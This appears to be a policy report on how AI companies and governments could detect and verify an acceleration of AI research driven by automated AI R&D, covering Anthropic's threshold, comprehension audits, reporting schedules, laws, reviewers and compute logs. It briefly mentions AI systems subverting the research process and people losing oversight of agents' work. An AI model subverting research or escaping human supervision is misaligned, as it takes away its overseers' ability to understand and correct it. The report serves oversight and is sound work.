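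The third rule puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to continue, and it suits an early-warning threshold best. It also gives companies a reason to measure well, since a company with poor data would have wide uncertainty intervals and would have to act sooner. Under the second rule, a company could avoid ever crossing the threshold by measuring badly.

Anthropic's policy does not specify which of these rules to use. It is more specific about the cause, requiring only that AI's role be plausible and substantial. METR's figure of 80% would clearly meet this requirement, and the roughly 44% that follows from Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute might too. The choice of baseline could matter more, since raising it from 15 to 18 index points a year would lower the acceleration to about 1.6.

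Frequent changes to the definition make the judgement harder to check. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covered. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the revisions may reflect only that difficulty. But outsiders would have more reason to trust a borderline decision if Anthropic also published the result under the previous wording.

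### How much progress happens before anyone is sure

Suppose a company needs six months of data to confirm that its rate of progress has doubled. By then it will have made as much progress as it used to make in a year. If the rate had quadrupled and confirmation still took six months, it would have made two years' worth.

A larger acceleration is easier to see, though. On Anthropic's index, a doubling takes about six months to stand out from the scatter in models' scores. The excess over the old trend builds up three times as quickly when progress is four times as fast, so two months might be enough. In general, if progress runs at r times its old speed, the wait is roughly

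6 / (r − 1) months.

The company also needs time to write up the result and decide what to do. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and they may describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. The last column of the table assumes that reporting and deciding take four months in total.

| Speed of progress | Wait for confirmation | Progress by then, at the old rate | Progress by the time the company acts |
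|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 18 months' worth | 24 months' worth |
| 2 times | 6 months | 12 months' worth | 20 months' worth |
| 4 times | 2 months | 8 months' worth | 24 months' worth |

At four times the old speed, two thirds of the progress comes after the evidence is clear, so faster decisions would help much more than better statistics. The two-month wait is also optimistic, because a company may not finish enough new models in that time to show a trend.

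Averaging over a long period adds another delay. Davidson's main warning sign is meant to warn of software progress reaching three times its old pace, and it goes off when the average pace over 18 months reaches twice the old one. If the pace doubles every year, it will already be about 3.2 times the old one by then. In the same scenario, Davidson's six-month version would go off at about 2.4 times the old pace, four months before the pace reached three times. If the pace doubled only every three years, even the 18-month version would give about a year's warning. A company should therefore choose the window according to how quickly it thinks progress could accelerate, and start early on any protections that take longer to build than the warning would allow.

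### Acting on forecasts and weaker signals

Companies can gain time by acting on forecasts. Anthropic's policy allows this by including a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". This is how Anthropic could declare the threshold met before any single model had met it. However, forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than trends. Zinner notes that the prospectus does not identify the future models or give the size and timing of the acceleration they are expected to bring. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them.

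A company could make its forecasts easier to check without revealing how it trains models. It could publish the probability that progress over the next six months will exceed twice the baseline, and later publish the outcome. After several forecasts, readers would know whether events the company called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time.

Tests of agents' research ability can also give an earlier signal than trends in finished models, but only while the tests are hard enough. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report, in which Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. Davidson's task-based warning sign needs new tasks whenever models begin to pass the old ones, because otherwise it would stay triggered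 and stop being informative.

A company can also combine several weak signals. Suppose it checks three every quarter: agents' test results, a staff survey and its compute multipliers. Each one detects 70% of real doublings and gives a false alarm in 20% of quarters without one. If the company acts when at least two go off, it catches 78% of real doublings and the false alarm rate falls to 10%. The improvement would be smaller if the signals shared the same errors, for example because enthusiastic staff also chose the tests.

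Even at that rate, a company whose progress never accelerated would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in two years of quarterly checks. A company that pauses over a false alarm loses revenue and may fall behind rivals with weaker protections. Repeated false alarms would also tempt its leaders to ignore the next alarm or loosen the definition.

How much evidence a company should demand before pausing depends on how much harm it would do to miss a real acceleration, compared with pausing needlessly. If missing one would do nine times as much harm, pausing makes sense once the probability of a real acceleration exceeds 10%. If the harms were equal, the company should wait until that probability exceeds 50%. People who disagree about thresholds often disagree more about this ratio than about the data.

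A false alarm does less harm if the first response is small. The company could respond to a first signal by repeating its measurements and restricting what its agents may do, and pause only if it finds stronger evidence. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences, but it does not define any. The limit on perplexity that OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed could be one such threshold, because a company can measure perplexity during training.

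### Testing whether people understand the work

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) doubt that any value of the automation metrics Chan and colleagues proposed can show when the risk has become excessive. They add that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what level its published figures on coding agents would trigger limits. They cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom worried that more concrete red lines have less to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion.

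The objection is right that a rise in AI's share of code from 80% to 95% does not by itself make a company more dangerous, because the risk also depends on how well people supervise the work. But a threshold can mark the point where a company needs stronger evidence of safety, rather than the exact point where danger begins, just as Davidson's doubling comes before the level he fears.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest directly testing whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Independent auditors select a contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. The contribution may consist of hundreds of separate code changes or agent runs. The people who directed the work then explain it without AI help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

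The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and how they did the work, but they need only be familiar with the main findings and the analysis. They do not have to explain why a model behaves as it does when nobody in the field can. No one needs to know everything, as long as some responsible person understands each important part.

If the team fails the audit, work on that contribution stops, along with any release that depends on it, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal. Auditing only a sample takes less work but can miss contributions that people do not understand. An audit of 20 random contributions has an 88% chance of including at least one of these if they make up 10% of the total, but only a 33% chance if they make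 up 2%.

There are signs that people's understanding of AI development is already declining. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects had more code but fewer comments per line from human reviewers. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may lose visibility into some of its processes as Claude does more of the work. Anthropic's planned logs of AI development would record that work, but the company would rely on AI to analyse them. The audits would show whether any person could still explain the work.

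An audit needs no historical baseline and can reveal a problem before a new model exists. But it needs a pass mark, and setting one requires deciding how much risk is too much. Teams could also memorise an AI-written explanation beforehand, and auditors would need enough expertise to notice.

The audits measure a different danger from an acceleration threshold. A team might understand every experiment it runs and still double the pace of progress, leaving governments and other companies little time to respond. It's also possible for a team to lose track of its agents' work while progress remains steady. A company could use an acceleration threshold to decide when it needs stronger protections, and audits to check whether its own staff still control the research.

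## Collecting and checking the figures regularly

A company can tell that it is approaching a threshold only if it has measured the same things in the same way for some time. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish, which Toner and colleagues call "patchy". A fixed schedule would make both changes and missing figures easier to notice.

### How often to measure

Figures that change quickly and are easy to collect belong in a monthly report. At Anthropic, the share of R&D work completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. At a constant rate of growth, that is about sevenfold every three months, so a quarterly report could have missed most of the change. Surveys take researchers' time, so running them once a quarter is enough. A company should test each model as soon as training ends, even if it does not plan to release the model.

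| When | What to collect |
|---|---|
| Every month, from logs | Work that AI completes with only high-level supervision; human interventions per experiment; compute by use |
| Every quarter | Staff survey; efficiency gains at fixed training compute; research staff and compute relative to their old trends; what agents may do without approval |
| When a model finishes training | Capability index; research tests at several budgets; the date training ended |
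| Every year | A randomised trial of labour uplift; new unpublished test tasks |

Each figure needs a written definition. For example, "high-level supervision" could mean one instruction an hour or one a week, and the share of research work that AI does under such supervision would differ greatly between the two.

Companies also need to define which tasks count as research. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a way to track research automation, named after the US government's database of what each occupation involves. Suppose a company lists 100 research tasks in its first year, and AI later takes over 90 of them while researchers take on 60 new tasks that AI cannot do. AI's share is then 90% of the original list but 56% of the current one (90 of 160 tasks). The company should publish both figures, because the first shows how much of the original work AI has taken over and the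 second shows how much work is left for people.

The baseline should stay fixed. If a company always compares its pace with the previous year's, and the pace rises by 50% every year, each report will give the same figure of 1.5, even though after three years the pace will be 3.4 times what it was at the start.

Methods will still have to change sometimes. Suppose a company reports that AI did 20% of its research in spring, then adopts a broader definition that would have given 30% for the same period. If it reports 36% for summer, AI's share seems to have nearly doubled, when under the new definition it rose by a fifth. The company should recalculate the earlier figures, keep the old ones visible and explain the change. It has to keep its raw logs and old models to be able to recalculate.

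### A sample report

The table shows a quarterly report from an invented developer. The baseline is a fixed period before AI contributed much.

| Figure | Baseline | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% | 14% (restated from 10%) | 20% |
| Code changes that AI mostly wrote and mostly reviewed | 2% | 35% | 46% |
| Human interventions per experiment, at fixed difficulty | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
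| Labour uplift, median staff estimate (middle half of answers) | 1.2 | 3 (2–5) | 4 (2–7) |
| Research staff, relative to old trend | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Experiment compute, relative to old trend | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Share of compute that runs internal agents | 3% | 12% | 17% |
| Yearly efficiency gain at fixed training compute | 3-fold | 5-fold | 6-fold |
| Capability index, best internal model | Rising 15 points a year | 158 | 163 |
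| Capability index, best released model | Rising 15 points a year | 156 | 158 |
| Speed of capability gains (95% interval) | 1.0 | 1.2 (0.8–1.9) | 1.4 (1.0–2.0) |
| Company's forecast that the speed will exceed 2 within six months | – | 15% | 25% |
| What an outside reviewer checked | – | Staff survey | 200 tasks from the first row |

Putting the figures on one page makes it easier to spot conflicts between them. The released models gained 2 points in the quarter, about half the baseline pace, while the internal ones gained 5, a third above it. Someone who saw only the released models would think progress had slowed.

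The staff's estimate of their own speed also looks too high. Efficiency now grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, so methods are improving about 1.6 times as fast on a log scale. With a labour exponent of 0.55, the extra staff and compute explain a factor of 1.2, and a labour uplift of 1.8 would explain the rest, but staff reported an uplift of 4. They could still be right if ideas have become harder to find or if the efficiency tests don't yet include their newest methods, and a reviewer could ask about both.

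### What governments and researchers want to know

AISI published its primer on 30 November 2026, partly to explain what evidence would help governments and the public track research automation. The primer warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. A government therefore needs to compare the pace of AI development with the pace of its own work. If an evaluation takes three months and a new generation of models arrives every six, the results are useful for three months, but if a new generation arrives every three months, they are out of date as soon as they are ready.

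AISI is also concerned that as AI does more of the work, each generation of models will have more influence on the next. According to the primer, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Regular reports could show when this stops being true.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measurements: how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These address AISI's concern about control better than its concern about speed, because none measures how fast capabilities improve. Anthropic publishes its capability index separately, so it could easily add the index as a fourth measurement.

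Toner and colleagues wrote their report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University after the July 2025 workshop. They marked three indicators as both especially valuable and feasible to collect immediately: the length of tasks AI can complete, measures of research progress such as compute multipliers, and researchers' own impressions. They considered some other indicators valuable but harder to measure, including how well AI handles "messy" tasks with unclear goals and whether it can keep learning as it works.

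They also suggest some unusual measures of how much companies trust AI's judgement. One is the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. Another compares the compute used for AI-designed experiments with that used for human-designed ones. AI would get little credit on either measure for carrying out someone else's idea, unlike in a count of who launched each experiment.

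The CSET report describes a four-rung ladder for tests of research ability: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. Evidence about the top rung may arrive only shortly before full automation, so Toner and colleagues suggest timing how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next.

*Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, reports Ajeya Cotra's proposal that companies publish their highest internal benchmark scores on fixed dates, perhaps every three months, so that they cannot time the figures to suit themselves. Companies now usually publish scores when they release a model, so a company far ahead of its rivals could hide the size of its lead by releasing models only slightly better than theirs.

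Cotra also wants companies to report the fraction of code changes that were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. This is more informative than the share of code that AI writes, because it shows how often people are barely involved. If AI writes 90% of changes but people review all of them, Cotra's figure is zero. The figure could also rise because a company has become careless, so it needs to appear beside a measure of errors. She would also track how much authority companies give AI over higher-level decisions, and have companies run randomised trials when they introduce new internal tools.

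### Why more data may not end the argument

Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence can settle in advance whether an extreme acceleration is coming. They describe four possible courses:

- AI automates more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next.
- AI automates more and more of the research, but improvements become so hard to find that progress levels off anyway.
- AI automates some tasks, and the remaining ones limit the pace.
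- Progress is rapid, but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

All four can look alike at first, with AI doing more of the work and researchers getting faster.

People can also fit the same observation into opposite views. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and predicted a sudden improvement once someone fixed them. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress think this will speed up the automation of the rest, and those who expect slow progress reply that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

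The finding now looks somewhat too pessimistic. METR's November assessment led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner, so evidence can change people's views about whether progress has accelerated. Evidence has done less to settle the workshop's main concern, whether the acceleration will compound.

Asking people to commit to predictions would make it harder for them to explain away contrary evidence. Cotra recommends the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Mogensen and Stockton, it asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters what will happen over the next six months, year and five years, including whether companies will say that AI has slowed their hiring. The panel could add questions about the figures in regular company reports. For example, someone who expects a runaway acceleration might predict that the speed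 of capability gains will double again within a year, while someone who expects bottlenecks might predict that it will stay flat even as AI's share of the work rises.

### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier AI require companies to assess and manage risks, but not to report regularly how much of their research AI does or how much it speeds up their work. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI did little to reveal such indicators.

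SB 53 took effect that month. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This last requirement comes closest to covering research automation, but the law defines a catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or financial damage a single incident could cause. A company whose research had doubled in speed would not have to report it unless its own assessment connected the speed-up to such an incident.

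SB 53 also has an indirect effect, because developers must follow the frameworks they publish and may not make materially misleading statements about whether they comply. If a company's framework includes a threshold for automated research, as Anthropic's does, the company takes a legal risk by misreporting whether it has crossed that threshold. A company could reduce that risk by making its threshold vaguer.

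New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. It does not require regular reports on research automation either.

The EU Code mentions the subject more directly, listing the ability to automate AI R&D among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for systemic risks. Developers send their assessments to the EU's AI Office. However, these assessments cover what a model can do, not how much research it does. Toner and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act may not apply to models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

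Britain's AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an Institute for Progress report (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), recommends that Congress pass a law on transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. It also recommends that companies publish information about trends in automation.

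In the most important disclosure of the autumn, a share prospectus, Anthropic said that it had met its acceleration threshold. Prospectuses come under a different kind of law, US securities law, which makes companies liable for misleading statements in them. But companies write prospectuses for investors, and those that stay private don't have to file one.

### Confidential reports and industry totals

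Governments could collect sensitive figures without publishing them. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting of four of their metrics, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. The four are AI's part in major decisions, the division of compute, compute's share of research spending, and the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process.

Cotra raised the idea of a third party that would publish anonymous totals, but expects that people could guess which company was which. With so few leading companies, totals would conceal little about each one. Suppose three equally large companies report an average automation share of 30%. If one has already published its figure of 26% and a second knows its own is 24%, the second can work out that the third's is 40%.

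A government agency could instead collect each company's figures and keep them confidential, as a central bank does with information from financial institutions. Cotra sees the appeal but prefers public disclosure, because researchers are still working out which indicators matter, and a small agency without enough technical staff might misread them or fail to convince anyone in time. She asks how well governments could have contained COVID-19 if they alone had seen the key data.

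Strict legal duties could also make companies less open. Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies already share information informally, and Toner and colleagues warn that a legal requirement might lead companies to let their lawyers decide what to share. They suggest that governments receive detailed figures while the public gets more general ones. For research automation, the public version could contain ratios such as those in the sample report. This would answer most of Cotra's objection, as long as the agency did not become the only body able to interpret the details.

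### Reasons to distort the figures

A company that reports a high figure for research automation can attract investors and ambitious researchers, because they expect its products to improve quickly. But the same figure can bring stricter safety rules if it crosses a threshold. A company may therefore want to give investors a higher figure than it gives regulators.

Anthropic's stock-market listing shows how closely these motives can overlap. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the company planned to go public on 18 November at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled on 5 November, and Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold.

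The episode is good evidence that Anthropic had a conflict of interest, but weak evidence that it distorted its figures. The order of events fits a company that understated its progress in August, when a figure below 2 kept it under the threshold, and emphasised it in November, when investors were watching. It also fits an honest company whose progress was speeding up. Anthropic's private estimate in August, which Brinsa describes, was also below 2, and METR's later estimate came from reviewers with no shares to sell.

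Companies can also mislead by leaving figures out. They have little reason to spend money collecting indicators that may count against them, and a company that never measures something has nothing to disclose. Commercial secrecy is a real concern, but a company can also use it as an excuse to withhold an embarrassing figure. A fixed list of required figures would help with both problems, because the company would have to mark each missing one as "not measured" or "withheld".

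### Published methods and evidence

The easiest check is for companies to publish exactly how they calculate each figure. Readers can then find misleading definitions, such as a productivity average that counts salespeople as programmers, but they still can't tell whether the underlying data are accurate or complete.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside reviewers should also publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views. Rival companies could learn from the evidence, and scientists with less to gain from rapid progress could join the discussion. Readers could also judge the reviewers, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. METR's November assessment fell well short of this standard because of Anthropic's redactions.

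### Reviewers inside the companies

Outside reviewers with access can compare a company's public statements with its internal data and identify weak reasoning. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report's argument did not account for how much research could speed up before full automation. METR had seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

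Reviewers could also make companies' figures comparable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month. The pilot examined the risk from misaligned agents, not the speed of research, but it shows that competitors can take part in the same assessment. Repeating it every quarter with a common set of research tests would show whether one company had secretly pulled ahead.

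Some reviewers now work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a six-person team from METR would get access like that of employees. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have more limited access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each working within an agreed scope.

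Reviewers who stay for months can watch a figure change and question the people who produced it, which makes it harder for a company to present only flattering data. But they may never hear about a project outside their scope, and they still rely on the company's own logs. Because METR is present at both companies, it can more easily apply the same method at each, but anything that method misses will be missed at both.

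It is also difficult to keep reviewers independent. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Salvaggio says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. METR has published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence. But any reviewer who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism. A law that guaranteed access would weaken that incentive.

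### Limits on redaction

Reviewers' findings matter less if the company can block their publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, but this is only mildly reassuring about the arrangement, because readers would never see a review that a company had vetoed.

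Under METR's newer arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions. Because METR has the right to disclose important redactions, a company cannot secretly remove the main evidence, but readers still have to trust the reviewer's account of that evidence.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication. When progress is fast, a delay can matter as much as a redaction, so agreements should set a maximum delay and let assessors publish the main ratios immediately.

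### Logs and public data

Complete records of computing use are harder to fake than surveys. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every GPU-hour with details such as the kind of work, the user and the model, then publish a summary. Dean and Larsen designed the system to verify a deliberate slowdown. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

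Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, for instance by labelling capabilities research as something else. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Figures that accurate would easily reveal the change in their example but could miss a gradual shift of a few percentage points each quarter. The logs also wouldn't measure how much researchers learned from each GPU-hour.

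Outsiders can use public data without anyone's permission. They can estimate a company's headcount and compute, test its released models, and check whether the results fit the company's account of its progress. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues noted that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up across the industry. A mismatch like this shows reviewers where to look, though it doesn't prove either set of benchmarks wrong.

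The main weakness of public estimates is that they come late. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the speed-up around the rise of reasoning models to April 2024. Its data include a model released in November 2025, so the analysis came at least 19 months after the change began. More frequent public testing could shorten that delay, but would still miss models that companies use only internally.
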